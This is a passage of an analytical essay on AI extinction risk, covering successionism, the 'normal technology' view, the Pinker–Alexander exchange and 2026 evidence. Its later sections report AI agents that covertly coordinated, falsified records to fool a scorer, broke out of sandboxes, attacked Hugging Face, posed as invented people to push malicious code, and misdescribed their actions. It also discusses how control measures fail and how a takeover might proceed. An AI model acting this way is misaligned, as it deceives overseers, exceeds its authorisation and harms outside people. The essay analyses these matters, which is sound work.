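The value of 80 also assumes that the machines are conscious. If they feel nothing, their civilisation is worth no more than the empty universe. Someone who thought the chance of consciousness was 50% would have to reduce the 80 to 40. Shiller calls doubt about whether we could ever know if machines are conscious "very reasonable", but warns that it leaves the moral question unanswered and that a better theory of consciousness could remove the doubt. Until there is such a theory, this doubt is a good reason to wait, because people could create successors later but could not undo their own extinction.

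Even certainty about machine consciousness would not give anyone the right to kill the people alive now, just as no one may murder a family to give its house to a happier one. When David A. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace if AIs decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton said he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. That doesn't answer the objection, because murder is wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with DNA. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that views like Sutton's amount to "playing dice with humanity's future" and that acting on them should be a crime.

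Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, and Shiller's proposal forbids force. This answers the objection about rights, but it also makes complete replacement unlikely, because some people will always want human children and Shiller accepts that they may have a right to have them. Consent is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable, since people who can't refuse haven't consented.

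The successors might also have bad values. Shiller assumes that people can design kind and wise creatures, but an AI that escaped its makers' control might care about nothing that we could recognise as worthwhile. Patel raised a similar concern about human descendants when speaking to Sutton. The Nazis were human, he said, and if we thought the next generation would be Nazis, we would worry about handing them power. Judging successors by an abstract standard such as complexity doesn't solve the problem. One reader of *Alignment and succession*, an essay against maximising such measures, defended a milder successionism but agreed that a formula could rate a giant table of random numbers above any civilisation.

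Sutton replies that human values are arbitrary too. At a University of Toronto event in 2023, which Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are best and asked who should decide an AI's goals. He likes to take the universe's point of view, but the universe has no preferences, so it can't prefer intelligent machines to people. Anyone who calls the successors worthy is judging them by human standards, such as curiosity or kindness.

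Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children. Parents try to teach honesty and a refusal to do harm, but they don't plan a child's whole career. Sutton was open to this. The approach would require developers to know how to give an AI lasting values, which is most of the alignment problem. People who hope for worthy successors therefore need a solution to that problem as much as people who want no successors.

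## The case that AI will remain an ordinary technology

People who fear extinction and people who welcome machine successors both assume that a mind far more intelligent than ours would have the power to remake the world. Some sceptics reject that assumption and expect AI to change a great deal, as electricity did, but over decades and with people in charge throughout. If they are right, there is little reason to prepare for either extinction or transcendence.

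The most careful version of this case is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They offer the title as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as something like a separate species.

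### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method, the products that companies build with it, and the adoption of those products. In slides for a talk, Narayanan uses language models as an example. Researchers invent the model, and a company builds a code editor around it. Some people then use the editor to make simple apps, and much later everyone might have software made just for them. The economy changes during adoption, though AI news is mostly about invention.

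A good AI method can still lead to a product that works poorly in practice. Epic, which supplies record systems to American hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests. When outside researchers checked it on real patients, it missed two thirds of the cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so it sometimes flagged sepsis that the doctor already suspected. Exam results can mislead in the same way, because passing the bar exam shows that a model can answer exam questions, which is different from the daily work of a lawyer.

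Adoption takes longest because people have to reorganise their work. Factory owners gained little from electricity at first, when they replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and redesigned the building. If a technology takes two years to invent, three to turn into products and fifteen to spread, using AI to make invention ten times faster would only cut the total from 20 years to 18.2.

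Where mistakes are dangerous, regulators and customers slow adoption further. California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year. But adoption can also be fast. Clio, which sells software to law firms, reported in 2024 that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that lawyers can use a chatbot for low-risk work, such as drafting letters, without letting it run a trial.

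*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this wouldn't make AI like earlier technologies. The argument from slow adoption explains why cures and profits may take decades, but a dangerous AI could do harm without having any customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were still being tested. To rule out catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need separate arguments about what intelligence can do and whether people can control it.

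### Intelligence and power

Human brains have changed little in the last ten thousand years, yet people have become far more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this power comes mainly from tools and institutions. A superintelligence would therefore have to compete with people who also have advanced tools, including other AIs.

They also think extra intelligence doesn't help much with some problems. No amount of it would help anyone predict a fair coin flip correctly more than half the time, and elections and wars may involve a lot of that kind of chance. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The writer Richard Hanania has made a related argument about diminishing returns to intelligence, which led to the email discussion in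 *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats intelligence as a kind of magic. But an AI could be dangerous without being able to predict elections. Extra ability may help much more with technical problems such as breaking into computers and designing viruses. The comparison with human tools also assumes that the best tools will keep doing what we want, which people worried about misalignment doubt.

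### Control by other means than alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think many AI safety researchers see control too narrowly, as mostly a matter of giving the machine the right aims. Engineers already have many ways to limit machines they don't fully trust, such as monitoring, audits, automatic cut-offs and giving a program only the access its task requires. For example, a company that uses an AI to pay its bills could cap the AI's payments at $1,000 a day and have a person approve anything larger. Even if the AI tried to rob the company, it could take only $1,000 a day until someone noticed.

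They also argue that the right place to stop misuse is often outside the model. A request for a friendly email doesn't reveal whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, but the recipient's email system can check any links in it. They expect people to spend more and more of their work directing and checking AI, and companies to want this because a poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They doubt that anyone would give the paperclip machine so much power, because a system that took instructions so literally would already have failed at smaller jobs.

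Several weak controls can combine into a strong one. If each of three controls stops 90% of dangerous actions, and they fail independently, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets through. But a capable AI could look for an action that gets past all three, and then the failures wouldn't be independent. It might also do smaller jobs well in order to be given a larger one.

The cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman thinks people would get another chance after such a failure. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, he says that bad things can happen short of extinction, after which people can step in. Shapira replies that he can't see who at the AI companies has a big red button to press. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports both views. Ordinary safeguards failed to contain the agents, but the damage was limited and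 the companies had time to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice follows from their doubt about superintelligence. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by strengthening its computer security, than let only a few companies build powerful AI. They warn that this restriction would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. A course page at Aalborg University points out that Denmark could mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is a normal technology, but might need entirely new institutions if it isn't.

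### What they have said since

In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in "AGI is not a milestone" that no threshold of capability will produce sudden effects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. In September they published a guide to the original essay, partly because readers kept taking "normal" to mean dull or predictable. They are expanding the essay into a book.

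That November, they and members of the *AI 2027* team also published a list of shared conclusions in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if people built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AIs shouldn't control critical systems. Their disagreement is therefore much narrower than the titles suggest, and is mainly about whether strong AGI is coming soon and how suddenly its effects would follow.

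### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker complained that discussions of extinction from AI ignored evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and the history of technology. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had helped to write *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate.

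Pinker declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He instead set out his arguments in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), where he called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". He mainly disputed the idea that intelligence is a quantity that can keep growing, from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment, not just by thinking.

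Alexander answered with an open letter of his own. He said his case needed only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argued that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just below the human level. He cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on many kinds of tests, so the models that translate best also tend to program best. He also cited a 2017 joke paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

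This reply succeeds against the claim that intelligence is too vague to compare. Pinker's record also supports Alexander. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (Aaronson 2022) reports that in a 2022 email discussion about GPT-3, Pinker was more impressed by the model's blunders than by its abilities. One blunder was failing to add one trophy to two, a sum GPT-4 could do easily. Pinker has since conceded that he underestimated what language models would be able to do, according to the Chinese technology site IThome.

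The study doesn't settle Pinker's point about knowledge, though, because a model that is better than people at every test can still have to wait for an experiment to finish. Alexander mainly defended a claim about how capable AI will become, while Pinker also doubted what that capability would allow it to do in the world. Someone could accept everything Alexander says about GPT-9 and still think it would need years of trial and error to overpower humanity. Amodei also cites the wait for experiments to explain why AI can't cure everything at once. The same wait would slow a machine designing new weapons, though perhaps not one that could use existing ones.

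### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

In his letter, Pinker also accuses the pessimists of confusing intelligence with a desire for power. He had earlier mocked the idea that a clever tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, makes the same objection. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals have a drive to survive, and sometimes to dominate, because they evolved by competing with one another. AI didn't evolve that way, they wrote, so it won't have such drives unless someone builds them in. LeCun often cites orangutans, which are very intelligent but mostly solitary and have little interest in dominating others.

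The usual answer, which some readers gave in the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, is that an AI could be dangerous without any lust for power, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. This argument is known as instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it to LeCun in 2019 with the example of a robot sent for coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid that even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

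LeCun replied that only very incompetent designers would build such a robot without a way to correct its objective when it misbehaved. He is right that AI need not want power for its own sake, but it could still seek power, as Russell argues. Their real disagreement is over whether designers would notice the fault and correct it in time, not over evolution, and the answer again depends on how hard alignment is. LeCun's confidence is reasonable for machines that people can still switch off.

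The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that we can't predict what an AI will do without knowing whether it really wants anything. That seems too strong, since engineers can predict that a chess program will defend its king without deciding whether it has desires.

According to IThome, Pinker also criticises the paperclip scenario for assuming that an AI would pursue a single goal with crazy persistence. This objection works against the scenario, especially now that chatbots usually understand what people mean. It is less effective against his opponents, who have moved on from this best-known illustration. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have a huge number of strange preferences. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) describes Alexander's position as being that a machine can have goals its builders didn't intend.

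### Pinker's answer in November

Pinker (2026) replied in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November. He began with the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and noted that 2027, the forecasters' most likely year, was about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because the year was their best guess for when the most powerful AI would arrive, and the deaths in the passage he quotes happen in 2030.

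He also objected to Alexander's estimates that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping out humanity. Robbins, who judges the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, quotes him calling such figures "moods with decimal points" and awards him the point. The criticism has some force, because there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a frequency. But "preposterous" is also a judgement of probability, just without a number, and someone who refuses to give a figure still has to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction.

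By then the two men agreed on much. Robbins notes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously, and he has admitted that he didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. He wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight, legal liability and human control. Alexander also wants better safety research, but he would add international agreements to slow AI down. If a superintelligence might arrive before the safety engineering is finished, Pinker's programme also needs the extra time that a slowdown would provide.

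### El Louadi's claim and the events of 2026

In El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the sceptical case rests on the historical record. Mohamed El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, wrote on 30 November 2025 that nobody had observed any of three things the doom scenarios require:

- AI that keeps improving itself without human direction
- AI that understands its situation and acts strategically on its own
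- misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to correct.

He concluded that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one, and that companies' growing power over jobs and data deserved attention instead. But for most of those sixty years no machine could do any research, so the lack of an explosion is very weak evidence against a future one.

His evidence that progress was slowing is also weak. He notes that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so improvements have to shrink as models approach that limit. He also finds no sudden acceleration in a smooth line of falling prediction errors. He calculated those errors from the growth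 in computing power, using a formula that assumes a smooth relationship, so the line could hardly have shown AI improving itself.

His three claims have not held up equally well. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, though that is still far from a machine improving itself on its own. The claim about strategic behaviour looks out of date, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together on something nobody had asked them to do. The claim about lethal misalignment still holds. The paper's evidence ends before 2026, so it cannot show that none of these things has begun since.

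### What would count against the position

Narayanan and Kapoor already expect AI methods to improve quickly, so their view is compatible with many impressive results. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, announced in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Even if the proof is correct, it wouldn't refute them, because it would show progress in AI methods, which needn't change how hospitals or governments work.

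Other observations would be much harder for them to explain:

- AI working alone clearly beats teams of trained people with ordinary software at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.
- Hospitals, courts and armies let AI make life-and-death decisions without human checks within a year or two of its becoming able to.
- AI designs and trains several generations of better successors while people contribute almost nothing, and the improvements don't shrink.
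- Agents repeatedly get past several separate safeguards, and people can't regain control within days or weeks.

The forecasting test is the most useful, because researchers can run it now and nobody gets hurt if the sceptics are wrong. The last test might come too late to help. A government that accepts the view of AI as a normal technology because adoption is slow could still monitor the laboratories, where a dangerous AI would appear before it had any customers.

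## Evidence on whether AI could and would end humanity

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let outside researchers examine work that AI companies normally keep private, and some of what they found bears on whether AI could end humanity. To do so, an AI would have to become capable enough to overpower people, pursue aims that conflicted with its instructions, and leave no survivors after taking control. There is now a good deal of evidence on ability and disobedience. There is much less on whether everyone would die, and most of it concerns how hard it would be to kill eight billion people.

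### Whether AI is becoming capable enough

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need to complete tasks that the model succeeds on half the time. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in 2023. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR couldn't give a more exact figure because it considers its current software tasks unreliable for measuring longer time horizons.

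Cheating also makes the measurement harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The model exploited faults in the test or broke its rules instead of solving the problem, so its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

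Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to overpower people. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is how well people can understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, as Sienicki and Sienicki admit, so nobody can calculate G. But the formula is a useful reminder that time horizons are evidence only about C_AI. A model with a horizon of a month might be safe under good supervision, and a weaker one might be dangerous if careless people gave it control of something important.

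Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, by 164 to 167. The index shows steady progress, but it also doesn't show how capable an AI would need to be to end humanity.

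#### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI can do the research that improves AI, progress might accelerate until people can't keep up, as Good predicted in 1965. OpenAI published figures on this in November, which the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day.

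The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 29% at building the environments in which models are trained and tested. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved, so the rise in success rates might not be due to greater ability alone. Its specialists also said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. One of them thought he was better than the AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he wasn't at all sure this would last.

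The figures for Anthropic are more dramatic. In September METR (2026) spent ten working days testing Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether AI was already dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. It later carried out a longer investigation with deeper access to the company. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its main conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He says the result surprised METR's staff. METR thought AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. At the bottom of the range, AI might therefore account for little more than a 15% increase in speed, while in the middle it would account for at least 50%.

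Doubling the speed of research doesn't by itself make progress self-sustaining, because the next improvement may also be harder to find. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to develop and then doubles the speed of research. If the next generation needs twice as much work, it also takes twelve months, so progress hasn't accelerated. If it needs only one and a half times as much work, it takes nine months, and if the pattern continues, the one after that takes less than seven.

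METR reported no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is the most important claim in the investigation, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind it. Zvi adds that the acceleration shows up clearly only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the rate was otherwise unchanged.

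OpenAI's own data show a much smaller change. On its internal version of Epoch's index, frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. A doubling would have meant 28 points a year. The two companies may differ, and the periods don't match, but OpenAI's figure makes it harder to treat METR's doubling as a fact about the whole industry.

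#### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* made dated predictions, so it can be graded. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the things it could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of its descriptive predictions had held up. Nine months later Zvi judged that METR's results from Anthropic were several months ahead of the scenario.

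The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks reality is falling further behind the scenario. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario, and extrapolations from METR's chart, with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. According to the forecasts he criticises, by 2027 AI should be able to do alone what would take a person years. But the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark, and real work is messier.

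Zvi and Naam are measuring different things, so both could be right. A laboratory can work much faster with agents that fail at half their tasks, if its staff can spot the failures and try again. Overpowering humanity, though, would presumably require long and messy projects with little room for mistakes, and Naam's data are closer to that kind of work. He has hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI, so he can't test METR's strongest finding.

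People who fear a runaway should become less worried if the time between comparable advances stops shrinking even as companies keep spending more on AI research. Sceptics should become more worried if METR's factor of two grows to four and then eight, other companies show the same pattern, and their researchers start to credit AI with most of the main ideas.

### Whether AI pursues aims against instructions

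On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began giving tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's makers estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs couldn't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and, while doing so, found that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

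*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

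Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task in the test. They did not use this method because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would examine how they got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

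The agents were surprisingly well organised. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Recruiters pressured agents to volunteer. When the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours quickly joined in. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious.

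Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records the investigators studied. The trials were small, and whenever an agent gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. That is only mildly reassuring, because people would have to rely on the same records to find out what the agents had done.

#### What the agents wanted

The incident supports a central part of the worry about control. The agents sought information, outside access and ways of hiding their conduct without being told to, because these helped them achieve other goals, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. They also did this while stating that it was wrong, so teaching an AI the difference between right and wrong isn't enough to make it behave well.

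But the incident doesn't show that the agents wanted to dominate anyone. They were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they wanted power after it. Some gave up their own chance of success, which is hard to reconcile with an instinct for self-preservation. This is only slightly reassuring, because agents that sacrifice themselves for a group may be harder to control than selfish ones.

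The test encouraged the misconduct by setting impossible tasks. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions matter most for predicting what a more capable system would do.

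The investigators also worked under constraints that limit what they could establish. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, though the investigators say they noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. The three of them had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had supplied about 5% of the attackers. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one failed to say plainly that a deceptive act was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies from the copies but couldn't rule them out.

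#### The British tests

In the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with another company's model. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about one in five of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

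In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on people being watchful.

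AISI had made this easier by giving the agents internet access, switching off the filters that normally block hacking, and never telling them to leave real people alone. So the agents weren't breaking an explicit order, unlike the ones at OpenAI that looked for another way to get their answers. A faulty prompt had also led some of them to conclude that they couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond it. But agents sometimes went beyond the exercise even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

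Like Wijk and colleagues, AISI concluded that the agents did all this to complete their task. It couldn't tell to what extent the agents thought the people they were deceiving were part of a fictional exercise. If they did think so, their conduct is weaker evidence of how they would treat people they believed were real. But it would then be risky to let such a system act in the real world, because it could mistake the real world for a test.

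#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also found related faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and shelved the model on 28 September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it also described its actions inaccurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI faced a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its limits. Customers want an agent that persists when a task gets hard, but persistence also made the agents in July dangerous.

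As models become more capable, their average alignment over a company's tests can improve while their conduct gets worse in the rarer situations that matter most. OpenAI had described the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reported that in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through software that its targets relied on (29% of runs against 6%, with OpenAI's filters switched off).

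OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi found it brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and very good at producing whatever an AI grader would reward. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits what happened in July. Perhaps companies are training models to get high scores, and the models then pursue them in ways nobody intended. This fault would be serious but more ordinary than a hidden plan against humanity, and it might be easier to correct.

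Sceptics can also point out that people caught all of these cases, though not always quickly. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access got online during training and consulted a public chatbot. The monitoring system sent an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

Researchers could test the two explanations by giving similar agents tasks that have clear limits and can be solved honestly. If the misconduct nearly disappeared, and stayed rare in stronger models, there would be less reason to expect hostile aims. Sceptics should change their minds if agents keep gathering access or resources when it can't improve any score, or if they work as hard to deceive people as these agents worked to deceive a scorer.

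### Whether loss of control would kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for national security work, examined this last step in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it. They asked whether an AI could make nuclear war, disease or climate change kill everyone.

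RAND researchers thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause human extinction. People are so numerous and widely scattered that the world's roughly 12,000 warheads couldn't kill them all directly, and the researchers expected some to survive the fallout and darkened skies. They were more worried about disease, but even one that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. An AI would also need some way to reach these survivors, many of whom would be isolated. Ordinary climate change would leave some regions habitable, so to cause extinction by warming, an AI would have to heat the planet deliberately on an industrial scale, which The Sociable calls "malicious geoengineering".

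RAND concluded that extinction caused by AI is possible but extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. The AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that could cause it, get people's help or deceive them for long enough to succeed, and then keep itself running after they were gone. Vermeer didn't think this justified shutting down AI research, but he wanted stronger safety measures.

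This is good evidence that a clever program could not easily kill everyone in today's world, but weaker evidence about an AI that has already taken over. The machines in *AI 2027* no longer need people's help by the time they kill anyone, and they would have years to look for survivors. RAND's first condition is that the AI aims for extinction, but an AI that kills people for their resources need not have that aim.

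RAND's study also considered only routes to extinction that its researchers could describe. It won't persuade someone who thinks a superintelligence would invent a better one, but it is difficult to see what study could. The argument that an AI would think of something is a reasonable warning, but very weak evidence that AI could end humanity.

Other RAND researchers have since become more worried about disease. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) criticise safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from written instructions. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical work to make a bomb. If practical skill is less of a barrier than experts assumed, AI could help more people to cause an epidemic. That would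 make a catastrophe more likely, but it doesn't explain how the disease would reach the last 800,000 people.

#### What each link in the argument requires

Sienicki and Sienicki, whose paper appeared on 8 October 2026, insist on this distinction. They break a typical path to disaster into stages. A dangerous process starts, affects the real world and spreads, and attempts to stop it fail. It then becomes a catastrophe for the whole of civilisation, and finally survival or recovery fails. Each stage needs its own evidence. The incidents of July 2026 are evidence about the early stages but not about the last two. Agents started something dangerous, affected a real company and involved hundreds of others before anyone stopped them.

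Simplified, the paper's formula for the chance of extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment is

P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + R

where P(C) is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe for the whole of civilisation, Q is the chance that humanity then avoids all three outcomes, and R is the chance of reaching one without any such catastrophe, for instance through a slow loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that P(C) is 10%, Q is 90% and R is 3%. The total is 4%, and three quarters of it comes from the slow route that involves no disaster at all.

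Much then depends on Q. People often recover from disasters, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that societies need only enough capacity for a viable future, not everything they had before. But if the catastrophe left a hostile AI in charge, it might try to prevent recovery, as a natural disaster would not. Q might then fall from 90% to 20%, which would raise the total from 4% to 11%.

#### Whether a victorious AI would spare people

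The best reason for hope is still that an AI with the resources of many stars could spare people by giving up a tiny fraction of those resources. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and Christiano has argued that an AI with even the slightest concern for people would leave the Earth to them. His 2023 estimates implied that about half of AI takeovers would lead to the deaths of most people.

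Yudkowsky replied to this kind of argument in 2024 that asking a superintelligence for the Earth's sunlight is like asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would hand it over. This defeats the idea that an AI would spare us just because doing so would take so little of its resources. It is a weaker reply to Christiano, because Arnault would presumably give up $77 to avoid killing someone if he cared about that person's life at all.

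An AI might also have to give up more to spare humanity at first. Before it could build in space, it would need the Earth's factories and energy, and rapid industrial growth could make the planet uninhabitable unless the AI slowed down. It might also kill people during the takeover, while they could still fight back. But it would have less reason to start a war if it could take control without one, and it might need human workers until it had enough robots.

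An AI that seemed to have won might also suspect that someone was testing it in a simulation, and treat people well as a precaution, since doing so would take little effort. But the same suspicion can make an agent more willing to harm people, because it has less reason to spare victims it believes are fictional. AISI couldn't rule out that its agents had believed this about their victims.

People's treatment of animals gives some support to both sides. We keep reserves for gorillas because many of us care about them a little, but we have also driven many species to extinction without meaning to. Slight concern protects only those it covers, so an AI with a faint preference for something like humanity might keep a few thousand people in comfortable captivity, or create new beings that it liked better.

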